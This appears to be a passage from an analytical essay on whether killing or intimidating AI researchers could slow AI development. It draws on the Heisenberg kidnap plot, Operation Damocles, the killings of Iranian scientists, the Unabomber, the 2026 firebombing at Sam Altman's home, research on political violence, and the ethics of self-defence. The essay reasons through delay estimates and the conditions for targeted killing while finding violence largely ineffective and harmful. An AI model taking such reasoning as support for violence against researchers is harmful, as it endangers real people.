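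Many of the dismissed scientists went to the United States, where they increased patenting in their fields. *German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) compared American patents in the research fields of émigré chemists with patents in the fields of other German chemists, and found that patenting by US inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. Émigrés may have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, so the economists also used the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when they could not have been choosing with America in mind, and still found a substantial rise. Patenting stayed high into the 1950s, according to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014). Moser explained in *Jews who fled Nazis revolutionized US science, Stanford economist says* (2014) that the study focused on chemistry because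 governments often classified physics research, so physicists did not patent it.

The émigrés helped mainly by drawing new researchers into their fields. This is good evidence that individuals matter, but it is also a problem for most forms of removal, because Germany got rid of these people and its rivals gained their knowledge. Exiling AI researchers, or frightening them into moving, would also give their knowledge to rivals. Killing a researcher stops that person from moving, but the victim's colleagues can still leave.

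### The plan to seize or kill Heisenberg

Hans Bethe was one of the physicists who lost a German post in 1933. By the autumn of 1942 he was working on the American atomic bomb, and a fellow émigré, Victor Weisskopf, consulted him about Werner Heisenberg, the most famous physicist still in Germany. Weisskopf then wrote to Robert Oppenheimer that it would be best to have Heisenberg kidnapped on a visit to Switzerland.

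William Tobey, a former American official responsible for nuclear non-proliferation, tells the story in an analysis that draws on Thomas Powers's book *Heisenberg's War* (Tobey 2020). He first published the analysis in 2012, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reissued it after the killing of an Iranian scientist in November 2020.

American and British officials ignored the kidnapping proposal for over a year. A sketch that Niels Bohr brought out of occupied Denmark in 1943 revived it. Heisenberg had given Bohr the sketch, and Bohr thought it showed a bomb, though it most likely showed a reactor. Oppenheimer formally assured General Leslie Groves, the head of the American project, that the drawing was not of a workable weapon, but Groves decided that he had to act anyway. By February 1944 officers of the OSS, the American wartime intelligence service, had a plan to kidnap Heisenberg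 and parachute with him into the Mediterranean to meet a submarine. If the Germans were about to catch them, they were to kill Heisenberg.

They dropped that plan. In November 1944, the OSS learned that Heisenberg would visit Zurich the next month and sent Moe Berg, a former professional baseball catcher. Berg had orders to put Heisenberg out of action if he gave any sign that a German bomb was close, and the decision was apparently Berg's alone. He sat through Heisenberg's lecture and heard no such sign. At a dinner later that week, he heard Heisenberg lament that Germany was about to lose the war, and the Americans gave up the idea.

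The people who made these plans were among the best-informed in the world. Several had studied with Heisenberg, and Oppenheimer thought his position in German physics "essentially unique". They may have been right about that, but his death would have delayed almost nothing. By early 1942, months before Weisskopf wrote his letter, the German army had given up hope of a bomb in time for the war. Papers that American investigators captured in Strasbourg shortly before Berg's trip showed how little the Germans had done, and conversations that the British secretly recorded after the war confirmed it. Bethe said in 1993 that the idea might have made some sense when he and Weisskopf suggested it but made none by 1944. Tobey suspects that knowing Heisenberg personally led the Allied scientists to overestimate his role.

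### Rocket engineers in Egypt, and two later killings

In July 1962 Egypt test-fired rockets that German engineers had helped to build, and President Nasser boasted they could reach any target south of Beirut. Israel feared the rockets would carry unconventional warheads. Its intelligence service, Mossad, began a campaign that became known as Operation Damocles. Mossad killed Heinz Krug, whose company bought equipment for the rockets, tried to kill an electronics expert, and reportedly sent threats to frighten others into leaving.

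Most of the Germans left within a few years, and Egypt never got a reliable guidance system. This is probably the most successful case on record, but it is hard to say how much the violence contributed. West Germany offered the engineers jobs at home, Egypt was short of money, and the programme depended on a small group of foreigners with no strong loyalty to it. The Swiss police arrested two men for threatening an engineer's daughter, the affair embarrassed Israel while it was building a relationship with West Germany, and the head of Mossad resigned in 1963.

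Two later killings had different results. Yahia El-Meshad, who led Iraq's nuclear programme, was killed in Paris in June 1980. The programme continued, and Israel bombed Iraq's reactor a year later, so it evidently did not think his death had removed the threat. Gerald Bull, a Canadian artillery engineer, was shot dead in Brussels in 1990 while he was designing an enormous gun for Iraq. The project ended with his death, although British customs officers seized parts of the gun within weeks, which would have been a severe setback anyway. If killing one person has ever stopped a weapon, this is the most likely example. However, nobody else was trying to build that gun, whereas many governments and companies want better AI.

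### The killings in Iran

Iran's nuclear programme is the most heavily targeted. Tobey lists a physicist who died in 2007, possibly in an industrial accident, two scientists killed by attackers in 2010, and another killed in July 2011. Garren's *Science Under the Gun* (2016) adds the deputy head of the Natanz enrichment plant, who died in an attack in January 2012. Iran variously blamed Israel, the United States and Britain, and all three denied it. Garren understands the attacks as partly intended to disrupt the programme by frightening the scientific community.

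Any effect of killing Iranian nuclear scientists is hard to see in the inspection records. Natanz had under 9,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at the start of 2010. By the end of 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 at its two enrichment plants, so the programme still had enough people to expand. The number might have grown faster without the killings, but sabotage of Iran's computers was also slowing the work in those years, so nobody can isolate the effect of the deaths.

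The side effects are easier to trace. Fereydoon Abbasi survived an attack in November 2010 and went on to lead Iran's Atomic Energy Organization. In September 2011 he told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, that it must "clear its name" of helping the killers. He pointed out that international sanctions documents had named the victims. In February 2012, a month after the Natanz official's death, attackers targeted Israeli diplomats in India and Georgia. Israel blamed Iran, which denied responsibility.

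Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, widely regarded as the architect of Iran's nuclear programme, was killed in an attack in November 2020. According to the *Bulletin*'s note on Tobey's article, the *Washington Post* reported that his death would have little effect on Iran's current work. Within a week, Iran's parliament passed a law that required enrichment to 20% and threatened to cut back inspections unless sanctions ended. Iran did both early in 2021. The bill existed before the killing, which may only have hastened its passage, but the killing is unlikely to have helped the people trying to keep inspectors in the country.

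By 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Attackers had killed ten of its scientists since 2007, according to *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, a June 2025 Georgia Tech article by the political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark. Iran still had no bomb, but that doesn't prove the killings worked. American intelligence agencies had long attributed it to a decision by Iran's leaders, who could have had many reasons for deciding against one.

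Israel's attack of June 2025, whose legality is disputed, was much larger. At least 14 nuclear scientists, including Abbasi, are thought to have died in it. Israel acknowledged the killings at once and called them a significant blow to Iran's ability to get weapons of mass destruction. It bombed nuclear sites at the same time, and the United States then bombed them too. The Pentagon estimated in July 2025 that the whole campaign had set Iran's nuclear program back by one to two years. Nobody knows how much of that delay was due to the scientists' deaths. Jordan and Whitlark describe the experts who died as potential successors to Fakhrizadeh, so Iran had several possible replacements for him by 2025. They add that thousands more scientists may work in Iran. Iran responded to the attacks by suspending cooperation with the IAEA.

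Opinions since then are mixed. According to a report carried by WWBL, and by WHMI as *Slain Iranian nuclear scientists raises alarm over uranium, expertise reaching black market* (2026), Iran can replace the scientists killed in American and Israeli strikes, but experts think the lost expertise will be harder to rebuild. The report is mostly about a new danger, that a collapsing state might lose control of its uranium and of the people who know how to use it. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association thought the risk of nuclear terrorism remained low for the time being.

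Jordan and Whitlark look beyond single cases, using a data set of nearly 100 instances from 1944 to 2025 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep an adversary from getting weapons of mass destruction. At least four countries targeted scientists in nine national nuclear programmes. They conclude that targeting may delay a programme, is unlikely to end one, and could make a government want the weapons more. They give no figure for the delay, and a reliable one may be impossible to calculate, because states attack the scientists of the programmes that worry them most and usually use sanctions, sabotage or bombing against the same programmes.

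In a talk reported by NDISC, a security research centre at the University of Notre Dame, Whitlark counted 48 killings and joked that this is not many if the strategy works and a lot if it doesn't. States may avoid an effective strategy because it is illegal or hard to carry out. Still, if killing scientists reliably stopped weapons programmes, one would expect at least one clear example among the 48.

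### When delay is worth having

Tobey gives the fullest analysis of what a state could gain from such killings. He thinks they could at most delay a weapons programme. These programmes involve hundreds of key people, and a country with enough scientists to start one will have enough to continue after losing several. He thinks that if Groves had died during the war, the US Army could very likely have replaced him.

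Killing scientists has two further attractions for an attacker. Fear might keep other scientists from joining the programme or staying in it. A state can also deny a killing more easily than an air raid, which may make retaliation less likely or less severe, although an air raid would probably do more lasting damage to the programme.

Tobey identifies five drawbacks to this approach. The first is that attackers rarely know enough to choose the right targets. They would have to understand a secret programme's daily problems and predict whose skills it will need next, which is harder than finding out who contributed in the past. Seniority is a poor guide, because the skills a programme depends on change as it matures. In the Heisenberg case, even close acquaintances guessed badly.

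Killing a country's scientists also gives its government a reason, or at least a pretext, to hide scientists' names and refuse interviews with them. Inspectors need both the names and the interviews. Tobey compares inspection to a mosaic and says that without access to people, inspectors would be missing half of the tiles. The programme will also guard its secrets more closely once a leak can get somebody killed, which weakens export controls and diplomacy because both depend on knowing what the programme is doing. Negotiations become harder because the other side is angrier and more distrustful. The victims' government may also retaliate. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said in 2011 that Iran would not, and Tobey takes the statement partly as a reminder that it could.

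He allows that such killings may sometimes make sense. If diplomacy has broken down, he writes, "even delay can be seen as victory". A year's delay might outlast a hostile government or leave time for sanctions to work. But he thinks a prudent state would consider killing scientists only if it had solid evidence of a secret weapons programme, the enemy running the programme threatened its existence and could not be deterred, and there was no credible chance of a diplomatic solution. The state would also have to care more about slowing the programme at once than about knowing how far it had got.

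Tobey also warns that a threat of annihilation distorts this kind of judgement. When the harm from inaction looks infinite, doubts about the quality of the intelligence or the side effects can seem irrelevant, and acting will nearly always look better than doing nothing. He ends by quoting Powers's remark about the Heisenberg plot that odd plans can look sensible to people who "know only enough to fear the worst".

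Delaying AI development might leave extra months for a treaty or for alignment research, but those months would help only if people used them well, and the side effects Tobey lists would hinder both efforts. A treaty would need inspectors, who would need laboratories to tell them who works on what. Alignment researchers often work in the same buildings as the people an attacker would want to stop.

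### How long a delay in AI

AI research is far more widely spread than any of the weapons programmes above. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, accepted more than 5,000 of over 21,000 papers submitted in 2025. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that about two-fifths of the researchers with papers accepted there in 2022 worked in the United States and more than a quarter in China. Iran's scientists worked on one government's programme, whereas AI researchers work for many competing companies and universities, so when one of these falls behind, the others carry on.

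Many of the methods are public. In 2017 eight researchers at Google published the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading language models. All eight later left the company, and Google and its rivals went on using the design. Secrecy helps only for a while. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept most of the training method to itself. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with similar results in mathematics and programming, along with the model's files and a description of how it had been trained. Epoch AI, which studies trends in the field, estimated in 2025 that models anyone can download were about three months behind the best ones on average. Followers learn from leaders, so they would probably slow down somewhat if the leaders disappeared. They would not have to start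 again, though. (Some skill exists only in practitioners' heads, and the comparison with nuclear weapons turns partly on how much.)

A simple model gives a sense of the size of the delay. Doubling the number of researchers does not double the speed of research, because people duplicate each other's work, wait for the same chips, and have to do some steps in order. Yudkowsky makes this point with the old joke that nine women can't produce a baby in a month. Suppose that the speed of progress varies with the square root of the number of researchers. If 1% of them disappear and nobody replaces them, the speed falls to √0.99, or about 99.5% of what it was. Progress that would have taken five years then takes

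5 ÷ √0.99 ≈ 5.025 years,

which is a delay of about nine days.

If 50,000 people do this kind of research, 1% of them is 500, far more than any recorded campaign against scientists has killed. The nine-day figure also assumes that the 500 posts stay empty for five years. If employers filled them after a year with equally good people, the delay would be under two days.

The square root is only an assumption. If speed were proportional to the number of researchers, losing 1% of them would delay the work by about 18 days instead of nine. The delay is short on either assumption, and a small added risk would outweigh its benefit. Suppose that every extra year of preparation lowered the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points. Nine days would then lower it by about 0.05 points. If the killings had a 1% chance of wrecking a treaty that would have lowered the chance of catastrophe by ten points,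 the expected loss would be 0.1 points, twice the gain. These numbers are invented, but anyone arguing for killing has to supply better ones.

### If talent is very unequal

One objection is that the model treats researchers as interchangeable, when they are not. In science generally, a small minority of people write most of the papers that others cite, which is why Azoulay and colleagues studied eminent scientists in *Superstar Extinction*. If the people removed did five times as much as the average researcher, losing 1% of the workforce would be like losing 5%, and the delay would be about seven weeks instead of nine days.

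The inequality is real, and the model needs some correction for it. But a person's share of past successes can overstate how much difference their absence would make. Whoever solves a problem first gets the credit, even if another group was a month away from solving it. This must happen often in a crowded field with large rewards, so credit is more unequal than influence. In the study of 452 deaths, outsiders also entered the field most readily after the loss of an especially accomplished figure, which is the opposite of what would follow from the objection.

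The objection also holds only if attackers can tell who will matter in the future. Physicists who had worked with Heisenberg for years misjudged this, even though their field was small enough for everyone to know everyone else. An outsider choosing from tens of thousands of AI researchers would have to rely on fame, which reflects past work, and that work would survive in published papers and in other people's skills.

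### Research that AI systems do themselves

All these estimates assume that people do the research, and this is becoming less true. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its AI system Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May. In September it reported that Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

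The companies produced these figures about themselves, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. Results from outside tests are less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Help Net Security reports that at OpenAI, a person still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

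If AI systems did a quarter of the work unaided, losing 1% of the people would remove only 0.75% of the total, and the nine days in the example would shrink to about seven. At present, the delay might instead be longer, because when one person supervises many AI agents, losing that person also interrupts the agents' work until somebody else takes over. How long that takes depends on how much supervision the agents need, which the laboratories are trying hard to reduce. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, software running in many copies at once will do a growing part of the research, and killing a researcher would not remove any of those copies.

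## Attacks on AI company leaders and staff, and what followed

As far as anyone knows, nobody has killed an AI researcher or executive to stop the technology. People have threatened to, and prosecutors say one man tried. These incidents and older campaigns of violence against scientists give some evidence about the side effects of such attacks.

### Kaczynski's bombs

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, sent or planted 16 bombs in the United States between 1978 and 1995, killing three people and injuring nearly two dozen. He wanted to bring down industrial society, but several of his targets worked with computers. One bomb killed the owner of a computer shop. Another severely injured David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, in 1993. Gelernter survived and went on working. Kaczynski later wrote to him that progress in computing was inevitable only because people like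 Gelernter made it so, and that there would be no progress without computer scientists. Progress does depend on computer scientists as a group, but losing almost any one of them would not stop it.

Kaczynski's bombs also harmed people he had not targeted. A university secretary opened a parcel meant for a computer scientist, and the man killed in the last attack had opened one addressed to his predecessor.

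Kaczynski's bombs won his argument some attention, but computing showed no sign of slowing down during the 17 years of his campaign. In September 1995 the *Washington Post* printed his 35,000-word manifesto after he offered to stop killing if it appeared. His brother recognised the ideas, and the FBI arrested Kaczynski the following April. In 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, quoted part of the manifesto in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a widely read essay that urged scientists to give up some dangerous research. Joy called the bombings murderous but thought the passage deserved an answer.

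### The threat of November 2025

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. According to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, an internal alert warned that an activist linked to Stop AI had expressed interest in physically harming employees and might have tried to get weapons. Fortune reports that callers told police a Stop AI cofounder was threatening to go to several OpenAI offices and murder people.

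Stop AI had already fallen out with him. According to the group's account, which City Journal summarises, he assaulted another member that week for refusing to let him buy a weapon with the group's money, then disappeared from his home. City Journal wrote that it was unclear whether he was the man police had heard about. He was still missing in April 2026, and no attack followed.

### The firebombing of April 2026

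Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. Security staff put the fire out and nobody was hurt. Later that morning, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. The U.S. Attorney's Office alleges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that he tried to break the glass doors and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside.

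State prosecutors have charged him with attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. He could be sentenced to 19 years to life on these charges, according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years, and possession of an unregistered firearm (the incendiary device), which carries up to ten. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May (Newsday, 2026).

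Prosecutors base their account of his motive mainly on the document they say he was carrying. They say he used it to warn of humanity's "impending extinction", admit trying to kill Altman and ask others to join him. He also allegedly wrote that if he was going to advocate killing, he had to "lead by example" to show that he was sincere. Essays published under his name earlier in the year are consistent with this. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes one that compares the arrival of advanced AI to stronger civilisations conquering weaker ones and praises the warrior who will kill for an idea.

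KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held* quotes Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, calling the case "a property crime, at best". The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, answered that the attack was targeted and that she would have brought the same case for any resident of the city, according to WTOP's *Suspect in Molotov attack at Sam Altman's California home* (2026). At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that Moreno-Gama has a mental health diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, meaning treatment instead of ordinary prosecution. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his lawyers were not seeking diversion at that point, and that Ward said Moreno-Gama was in acute psychosis during the attack.

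The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. Such a hearing decides only whether there is enough evidence for a trial, so in July the allegations were still far from proven. Police had also been investigating whether he had help. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, describes their search for a woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf, but that call is weak evidence that she was an accomplice.

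Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a shot from a moving car near the same house. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge (firing a gun carelessly). The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* treats the shooting as a separate incident and reports no link to Moreno-Gama or to AI. The evidence does not support counting it as a second attack on Altman.

### How activists, OpenAI and officials responded

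The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called for a pause in AI development in 2023 and is PauseAI's largest funder, joined PauseAI and Stop AI in condemning the firebombing. Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. These groups would condemn an attack whatever they privately thought, so their earlier conduct is better evidence of their views. In December 2025 Moreno-Gama wrote on PauseAI's public forum that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. According to PauseAI, he had posted 34 messages there in about two years, none of which explicitly called for violence. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told Fortune that she had expelled Stop AI's founders because they favoured breaking the law, even peacefully. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025.

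The campaign soon lost time and goodwill because of the attack. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when it happened. When she landed, she had to answer questions about a man she had no reason to think was much involved with her group. Some members of Stop AI became nervous about being associated with the case, but Valerie Sizemore, one of its leaders, told Fortune that nonviolent organising matters more now because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

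Altman did not announce any slowdown. In a blog post that SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026) quotes at length, he published a photograph of his husband and child, hoping to deter the next attacker. He wrote that fear of AI is justified and that OpenAI needed to operate "in a more predictable way", and he asked everyone to tone down their rhetoric and tactics. He said he had underestimated the power of words, apparently referring to a critical magazine profile that he had called "incendiary", a word he later withdrew.

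Less is public about security. During the November scare, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had told staff to take off their badges when they left the building and to avoid clothes with the company's logo. Such precautions don't slow research. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* predicted that outside auditors would lose access, which would be more serious. There is no public sign that either incident led to this, but companies have little reason to announce that they have become less open.

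After the firebombing, acting attorney general Todd Blanche said that violence cannot be a normal way to express disagreement about a technology. US attorney Craig Missakian promised to treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy. Ward accused prosecutors of exploiting a young man's illness to gain politically and win a billionaire's support. Critics of the movement also used the attack, mostly to argue that the movement's warnings had caused it.

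### Whether warnings of extinction incite violence

Incitement is a narrow crime in the United States. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the state can punish someone for advocating violence only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A book that says AI will kill everyone falls far short of that standard. The critics make a looser claim, that such warnings will predictably push some listeners into violence and that the speakers share the blame.

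Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, makes this case in Fortune. She accepts that Elmore never advocates violence, but thinks anxious young people in search of a purpose can become radicalised when prominent figures keep telling them that extinction is imminent. She considers the November lockdown a clear warning sign. Techdirt adds that the Stop AI cofounder had said almost any action was justifiable because OpenAI was going to kill every living thing on Earth.

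Her argument does not require the typical listener to be dangerous. If a warning reaches 20 million people and one in 10 million responds by attacking someone, there will be two attacks. A speaker could have foreseen that there might be attacks, even though nobody could have said who would commit them.

However, the same calculation applies to any alarming message that reaches enough people, including true ones about wars, epidemics or pollution. If AI really might kill everyone, keeping quiet about it could lead to far more deaths than two attacks. A rule against such warnings would also have to cover the companies, since Altman himself signed a 2023 statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

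Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks violence could become more likely if people's concerns are ignored. He told Fortune that the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints. PauseAI warns that people without peaceful outlets may act alone. This is plausible, but both Moreno-Gama and the Stop AI cofounder had found peaceful groups, which evidently did not calm them.

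There is little direct evidence about how language affects political violence. In *Fueling the Fire* (2014), the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe showed Americans political messages with or without mild violent metaphors, such as "fighting" for a policy. The metaphors did not increase support for political violence overall, but they increased it among people with aggressive personalities. That is a good reason to avoid talk of war and enemies, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of plainly stating that a technology is dangerous.

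It seems fair to blame speakers for what they could easily leave out, such as personal abuse or the claim that lawful methods are exhausted. The same standard applies to people who taunt activists by daring them to prove their sincerity by bombing AI companies. Moreno-Gama's alleged remark about proving his sincerity is uncomfortably close to that dare. Nobody has shown that he heard it, but such a taunt is at least as likely to provoke an unstable person as a warning about AI is.

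### Research on whether violence works

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, 2011) is the best-known study of violent and nonviolent campaigns. It compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or win independence. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan attributed the difference largely to participation. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 participants, four times as many as the average violent one, because far more people will join a march than an armed group. Chenoweth later reported that both kinds had become less successful, with under 34% of nonviolent campaigns and about 8% of violent ones succeeding since 2010.

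These campaigns began under different conditions, though. People may take up arms mainly where peaceful protest is hopeless, in which case violence would look ineffective even if it helped. Chenoweth and Stephan adjusted for differences such as the type of government, but no adjustment can fully remove this problem. They also counted only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants, which leaves out peaceful movements that never grew that large.

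Others object to the label "nonviolent" because many of the campaigns that the study counts as nonviolent included riots. In *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018), Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley studied 103 undemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004 and found that both riots and peaceful protests made political liberalisation more likely. This is a serious criticism of the claim that any violence ruins a campaign, but rioting in a mass uprising against a dictator has little in common with one man's attack at an executive's gate.

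Max Abrahms's *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006) is more directly relevant. It found that the 28 groups then listed by the United States as foreign terrorist organisations had achieved three of their 42 policy goals, or about 7%. Groups that mostly attacked civilians did worse than those that mostly attacked soldiers. Abrahms thinks that people infer attackers' goals from the effects of their attacks, so when civilians die, the public concludes that the attackers want to destroy its society and sees no point in making concessions. Someone who firebombs an executive's house might want a treaty, but many people will conclude that he simply hates technology or the rich.

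Abrahms's sample makes failure look more common than it was. It would leave out any group that had won and disarmed before 2001, or whose leaders had become respectable. For example, the Irgun, a Jewish underground group, bombed the British headquarters in Jerusalem in 1946 and killed 91 people. Britain left Palestine two years later, and the Irgun's commander eventually became prime minister of Israel. Once violence has succeeded, people tend to call it a liberation struggle rather than terrorism. Robert Pape's 2003 study of suicide attacks found better results for the attackers. Six of the 11 campaigns it counted as completed between 1980 and 2001 were followed by significant concessions, though most of these were partial.

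A campaign for a law on AI has to win over voters and politicians, which makes the American civil rights movement a more useful comparison. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examined Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 and found that counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in presidential elections. To isolate the effect of violence, Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after the murder of Martin Luther King. Rain keeps people off the streets but has no obvious link to their politics, so it works a little like a random experiment. He estimated that the violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points and probably decided that year's election.

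The range is wide, and the result may not hold everywhere. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019) found that support for spending on public schools rose in Los Angeles after the 1992 riot. Rioters may get a hearing that a lone attacker would not if many of their neighbours share their grievance.

Experiments avoid the problem of unequal campaigns because researchers decide at random who reads about violence. In 2018, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran one with about 800 people, who read about a clash between white nationalists and anti-racist protesters. Those who read that the anti-racists were violent thought them less reasonable, supported them less, and supported the white nationalists more.

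In two experiments with 2,772 people, published in 2022, the same three researchers found a result more encouraging for a defender of violence. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement and another group in the same movement. They supported the moderates more if the other group used radical tactics such as property destruction, because the moderates looked more reasonable by contrast.

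This is probably the best evidence that an attack could help a cause. However, the participants read short descriptions that made clear which group was which, and the contrast only helps moderates if the public can tell them from the attackers. In April 2026, reporters were asking PauseAI about a man who had posted on its forum, and Fortune had to explain that PauseAI and Stop AI were different organisations. The experiments also measured opinions shortly after people had read a text, so they could not show what happens when a government reacts with arrests and new laws.

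None of these studies isolates the effect of a death. *Hit or Miss?* (2009), by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, comes closest. It compared assassinations of national leaders with serious attempts that failed, because luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. A move to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat was killed than after a failed attempt, but killing democratic leaders had no such effect. An AI company with a board, investors and several possible successors is much more like a democracy in this respect.

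The literature may be biased towards nonviolence. Most scholars would rather find that peaceful methods work, and a study that recommended murder would be hard to publish. Concessions to violence are also easy to miss, since a company that slowed down out of fear would probably give another reason. So the research does not show that violence always fails. It somewhat better supports the narrower claim that violence against civilians tends to put off the people whose support a campaign for legislation needs.

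### Attacks on animal researchers

Fear can make individuals stop their work. In 2006 Dario Ringach, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), told animal rights activists that they had won and that he was giving up research on monkeys. He had been harassed at home, and extremists had recently left a firebomb meant for one of his colleagues on the doorstep of the colleague's elderly neighbour, where it failed to go off. In Britain, a farm that bred guinea pigs for laboratories closed after a long campaign in which activists stole the remains of one of the owners' relatives from her grave. Cambridge University dropped plans for a primate research centre in 2004, partly because of the cost of security.

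The research continued without them. Scientists in Britain performed about 2.7 million procedures on animals in 2000 and 4.1 million in 2013, and much of the increase came from breeding genetically modified mice. American laboratories used about 62,000 monkeys and other primates in 2006, the year Ringach gave up, and nearly 76,000 in 2017. The campaigners wanted these totals to fall to zero, though the totals might have risen faster without the intimidation.

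After extremists burned the car of David Jentsch, another UCLA neuroscientist, in 2009, he organised a rally in favour of animal research that drew several hundred people. Ringach also began defending the field publicly. In Oxford, a teenager had started a movement supporting animal research in 2006, and the university finished building the laboratory that activists had tried to stop.

The British and US governments sided with the researchers. A campaign of intimidation that began in 1999 drove away the bank and insurers of Huntingdon Life Sciences, an animal-testing company, so the Bank of England gave it an account and a government department insured it. In 2005, Parliament made it a crime to threaten or commit certain unlawful acts against a company's suppliers in order to harm animal research. The US Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act in 2006, and in 2008 California passed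 a law to protect researchers. Courts in both countries imprisoned leaders of the campaign against Huntingdon, and the company outlasted the campaign.

AI companies are richer than Huntingdon was, and governments care more about their work. They could pay for guards and fill vacancies more easily than a university department could. A frightened AI researcher might quit, as Ringach quit his research on monkeys, but even Ringach's field kept growing, with few people and little money.

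American experiments on chimpanzees did end, but by a different route. Campaigners had spent years lobbying Congress and federal agencies. In 2011 an expert committee of the Institute of Medicine concluded that most of the research was unnecessary, and in 2015 the National Institutes of Health announced that it would retire its remaining research chimpanzees.

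## When a person may be harmed to protect others

Even if, contrary to the evidence so far, killing a particular AI researcher would lower the risk of extinction, it might still be wrong. The third premise of the argument for elimination is that harming such people is permissible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) distinguishes two ways of defending a claim like that. A lesser-evil justification grants that the victim had a full right to life but holds that the lives saved outweighed it, so it has to address the constraints and thresholds discussed earlier in relation to the size of the stakes. A liability justification holds that the victim had, through their own conduct, lost the right not to be harmed in defence of others, and was therefore liable to defensive harm.

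The encyclopedia's first example is a man who tries to murder someone out of jealousy over their success. The victim can survive only by throwing a grenade that will kill the attacker. Nearly everyone except strict pacifists thinks the victim may throw it.

### The conditions for defensive killing

The jealous attacker meets every condition that philosophers usually discuss. His threat is wrongful, because the victim has done nothing to lose protection from harm. (A police officer who draws a gun on an armed robber also threatens someone, but the robber gains no right to shoot back.) The attacker is responsible for the threat, because he chose to attack. The grenade is necessary, because nothing less harmful would stop him. If the victim could lock a door instead, throwing the grenade would be wrong. The harm is proportionate, but it would not be if the attacker only wanted to break the victim's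 finger. The threat is imminent, because he is about to carry it out.

Guilt for past acts is not one of the conditions. When American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, President Obama said that "justice has been done", as if the killing were a punishment. In *Targeted Killing*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2012) argues that such killings can be justified only as defence, if at all. Someone who built dangerous AI systems for ten years and then stopped might deserve blame, but killing them would not protect anyone. On McMahan's account, past conduct matters mainly as evidence of what someone will do next.

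Necessity depends on who is harmed as well as how badly. In an example from McMahan's *The Limits of Self-Defense*, a victim can stop an attacker either by breaking the attacker's arm or in a way that injures an innocent bystander less severely. The victim should break the arm, because the attacker is liable to that harm and the bystander is not. A defender of elimination could use this point against a ban on advanced AI, arguing that a ban would deprive millions of innocent people of a useful technology, while a killing would harm only someone responsible for the danger. But harm to a liable person still counts, and losing access to a product is far less bad than dying. The argument also assumes that the researcher is liable, which the defender has to prove.

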